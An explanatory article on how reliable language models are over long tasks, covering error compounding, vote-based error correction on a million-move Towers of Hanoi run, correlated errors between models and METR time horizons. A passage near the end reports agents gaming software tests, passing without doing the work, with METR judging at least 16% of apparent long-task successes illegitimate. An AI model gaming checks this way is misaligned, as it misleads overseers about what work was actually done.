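Language models are far too large for the solvers that verify collision avoidance networks, so nobody can prove that one will get through a long task without errors. But unreliable parts can still make a reliable system. Computer memory and data links, for example, routinely correct flipped bits. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a language model. The system it describes made more than a million moves in a row without a mistake, even though the small model it used sometimes gave wrong answers.

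### The argument that errors must accumulate

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of making the answer incorrect. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

The same formula applies to the steps of a task. With an error rate of 1% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

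Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes errors are independent and that no later step can undo them. LeCun's own slide, which PPC Land quotes, included the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

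If later steps can undo errors, the chance of being off track does not keep growing with the length of the task. Suppose a system goes wrong in 1% of its steps, but at each later step has a 20% chance of noticing and correcting the error. In the long run it is off track about 1/(1 + 20) of the time, or 5%, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million.

### A puzzle with 1,048,575 moves

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. When earlier researchers asked reasoning models for the complete list of moves, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell sharply to zero.

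Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for one move at a time. Each request contained the rules, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The request also stated a method that always works: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve that disk. Because each request was short, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew.

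The system threw away any answer that had the wrong format or was longer than 750 tokens. Long answers often contained confused, circular reasoning. About 10% of answers above 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 of the shorter ones.

For each move, the system repeatedly asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, until one answer had three more votes than any other. The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

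### How voting suppresses errors

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, and that all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by reaching a lead of k. For k = 3, one such sequence is right, wrong, right, right, right, which has a probability of p⁴(1 − p). Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the rival wins, with a probability of p(1 − p)⁴. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so in every such pair the right answer's victory is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the rival's. The overall chances of winning must have the same ratio, and one of the two answers eventually wins, so

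chance that a move is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a task of s moves, the chance of a perfect run is this number multiplied by itself s times:

chance of a perfect run = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With p = 99%, the fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/99. These are the results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Required lead | Chance that a move is wrong | Wrong moves expected | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
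| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 98.9% |

Requiring a lead of four votes instead of three adds only about one vote per move, but it raises the chance of getting every move right from one in three to near certainty.

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate per move by about 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead is therefore roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of moves. For a 90% chance of a perfect run, 20 disks need a lead of 4. The 64-disk version in the legend behind the puzzle takes 18 quintillion moves and needs a lead of 11. The total number of votes still grows slightly faster than the number of moves, so a long task takes a lot of computation.

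Lower accuracy makes voting much less efficient. If each vote were right 60% of the time, the 20-disk puzzle would need a lead of 40 votes. If a wrong answer were more common than the right one, requiring a larger lead would make that wrong answer more likely to win.

The formula also shows why Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into single moves. If each vote covered 1,000 moves, with 99% accuracy on each move, only about one vote in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would have to discard nearly all of them.

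### What the perfect run depended on

The one success is limited evidence, since a system that succeeds only half of the time could easily have produced it. The course of the voting is stronger evidence, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round, as the formula predicts.

The formula assumes that votes on the same move are independent and that no move is much harder than the others. Neither assumption was quite true. If both had been, the first two votes should have both been wrong on at most one or two moves. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers improved average accuracy slightly, but it mattered more that it removed some of these shared errors.

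Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some answers mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. They therefore moved disk 13 onto disk 2, which is illegal. By luck, these wrong answers recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so the system counted them as two answers and split their votes. The right answer won, and further sampling confirmed that it was the most common one. If it had been slightly less common than the mistake, voting would have made the run fail.

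Towers of Hanoi is also an unusually convenient task. The model did not have to find a method, every move was about equally easy, and two votes agreed only if they matched exactly. In a software project, two good programs rarely have the same text, and a poor design decision may go unnoticed for many steps. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and they mainly tested how well the model carried out a plan.

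They first tried the latter on multiplication. Their agents proposed ways to split each problem into simpler ones, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini got all the five-by-five-digit problems right and about 95% of the six-by-six-digit ones. The system did not have to find a product in a single pass, unlike the transformer that failed to learn the middle digits.

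### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers hoped for similar gains from voting among separately written versions of the same program, an approach called N-version programming. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson measured how often such versions fail together. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

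Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

The students had not copied from one another, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for only one of the two possible angles, 0° and 180°. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independent errors predicts, but not that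 it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Most of the failures occurred because programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different companies' models, and in different languages, made this same mistake.

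Ron and colleagues then took majority votes within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they see as strong support for the method. Part of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting also did little against the mistake that several programs shared. About 32% of the groups still failed on some tests, and these groups averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, probably because two of their three programs had the same fault.

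### Shared errors between language models

More voters can't remove a shared error. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on 95% of questions, but only 40% of the time on the other 5%, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 96%. As the number of votes grows, the majority becomes almost certain to get the ordinary questions right and the difficult ones wrong, so its accuracy approaches 95%, slightly below that of a single answer. *Odds Law* (2026) shows more generally that, when each vote is either right or wrong and the number of voters is unlimited, the majority's error rate equals the probability that shared causes push the individual voters' accuracy below one half. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that the right answer can win with less than half of the votes when the wrong answers differ from one another.

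A single such step can make a long task likely to fail. If each vote on one move in the 20-disk puzzle had a 40% chance of being right and otherwise went to the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of four votes would give that move only a 16% chance of being right. The whole run could then succeed at most 16% of the time, however accurate the votes on other moves were.

Using several models helps if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may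 come from the questions, because some wrong options are plausible enough that people choose them too.

Other tests measured how much this limits voting in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found that all 67 were wrong on 17 of them. A standard statistical model, applied to the models' errors in pairs, predicted fewer than half as many such problems. No vote among the 67 could get more than 94.8% of the problems right, because a vote can only choose an answer that some model gave.

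Correlation also reduces the value of using models to check one another. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined vote is about as steady as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

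Choosing models from different companies reduces the correlation, but not always the number of shared errors. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept the same false claim in 4% of cases when their errors are uncorrelated, 9.8% when the correlation is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method of reading the models' internal judgments, and it rose slightly by another. Using more accurate models as judges would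 often help more than using more varied ones.

### Whether agents correct their own mistakes

AI agents can review their work during a long task, and they do correct many errors, so LeCun's second premise need not hold. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. An agent that could not recover from mistakes would rarely finish such a task.

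Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. The agent keeps its past work in its context, and the network may continue a pattern of errors as it would any other pattern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. The researchers read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated earlier errors until the run failed. They estimated that this had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (an online shopping simulation) and 48% on ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). They warn that deciding which step was wrong is partly subjective.

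Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Capable models made a profit in most runs, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks. But every model also had runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was, so a lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

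Both premises of the compounding formula are therefore wrong for agents, but the effects partly offset each other. Agents can recover from single errors, which makes the formula too pessimistic, but errors can also cause more errors, so some runs fail where the formula predicts success. Meyerson and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each request only the current position, without the history of the run. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) takes a less drastic approach. It divides a long task into stages and has a separate process check each one, because agents often lose track of what they have finished and misjudge whether their work is complete.

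### What an external checker adds

A vote needs the right answer to be the most common one. A checker only needs the right answer to turn up at some point. Suppose that a model gives a right answer with probability p, and that a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts, the final answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

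Here is how a checker with f = 1% compares with voting, if there is again only one rival answer:

| Accuracy of one answer | After voting with a lead of 4 | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.999999% | 99.99% |
| 60% | 83.5% | 99.3% |
| 40% | 16.5% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 91.7% |

Checking works much better than voting unless the model is already very accurate, in which case voting works better. With a perfect checker (f = 0), even the 10% model would always get the right answer eventually, after ten attempts on average. On the Colombian law test, a perfect checker would raise accuracy from the vote's 84.3% to roughly 98.4%, the share of questions that at least one model got right.

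In Towers of Hanoi, a few lines of ordinary code could have been that checker. Both wrong answers to move 10,241 put a larger disk on a smaller one, so a test for legal moves would have rejected them. The proof checker Lean similarly rejects invalid steps in mathematical proofs, so a model can make thousands of failed attempts without affecting the final proof. But a person still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

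Software tests are weaker, because a program can pass them and still be wrong. They are weaker still if the agent knows how they work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. The table's f = 1% means that the checker wrongly accepts only 1% of bad answers, but an agent that searches for ways to pass without doing the work can push f much higher, and more attempts give it more chances to find one.

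The way cheating is scored can greatly change a measurement of a model's ability. METR estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% chance of success. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

### How much shorter reliable tasks are

METR calls this measure the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an agent is likely to succeed half of the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is likely to succeed four times out of five. METR fits a curve to each agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks and reads both figures from it. Metavert collected the results for models from early 2026, the latest with both figures:

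| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |

If agents made unrecoverable errors at a constant rate per hour of work, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. The ratio is higher for every model in the table. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Voting over repeated attempts could help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

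The estimates for the longest tasks are very uncertain. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 5 to 61 hours, and METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable because its test set has so few tasks of that length. METR (2026) also found that the results depended more on the method of analysis as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one error in the statistical method lowered some recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

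Many uses need more than 80% reliability, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the error rate were constant, the 99% horizon would be 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or about ten minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The true figure is probably lower, because the 80% horizon is already well below what a constant error rate would give.
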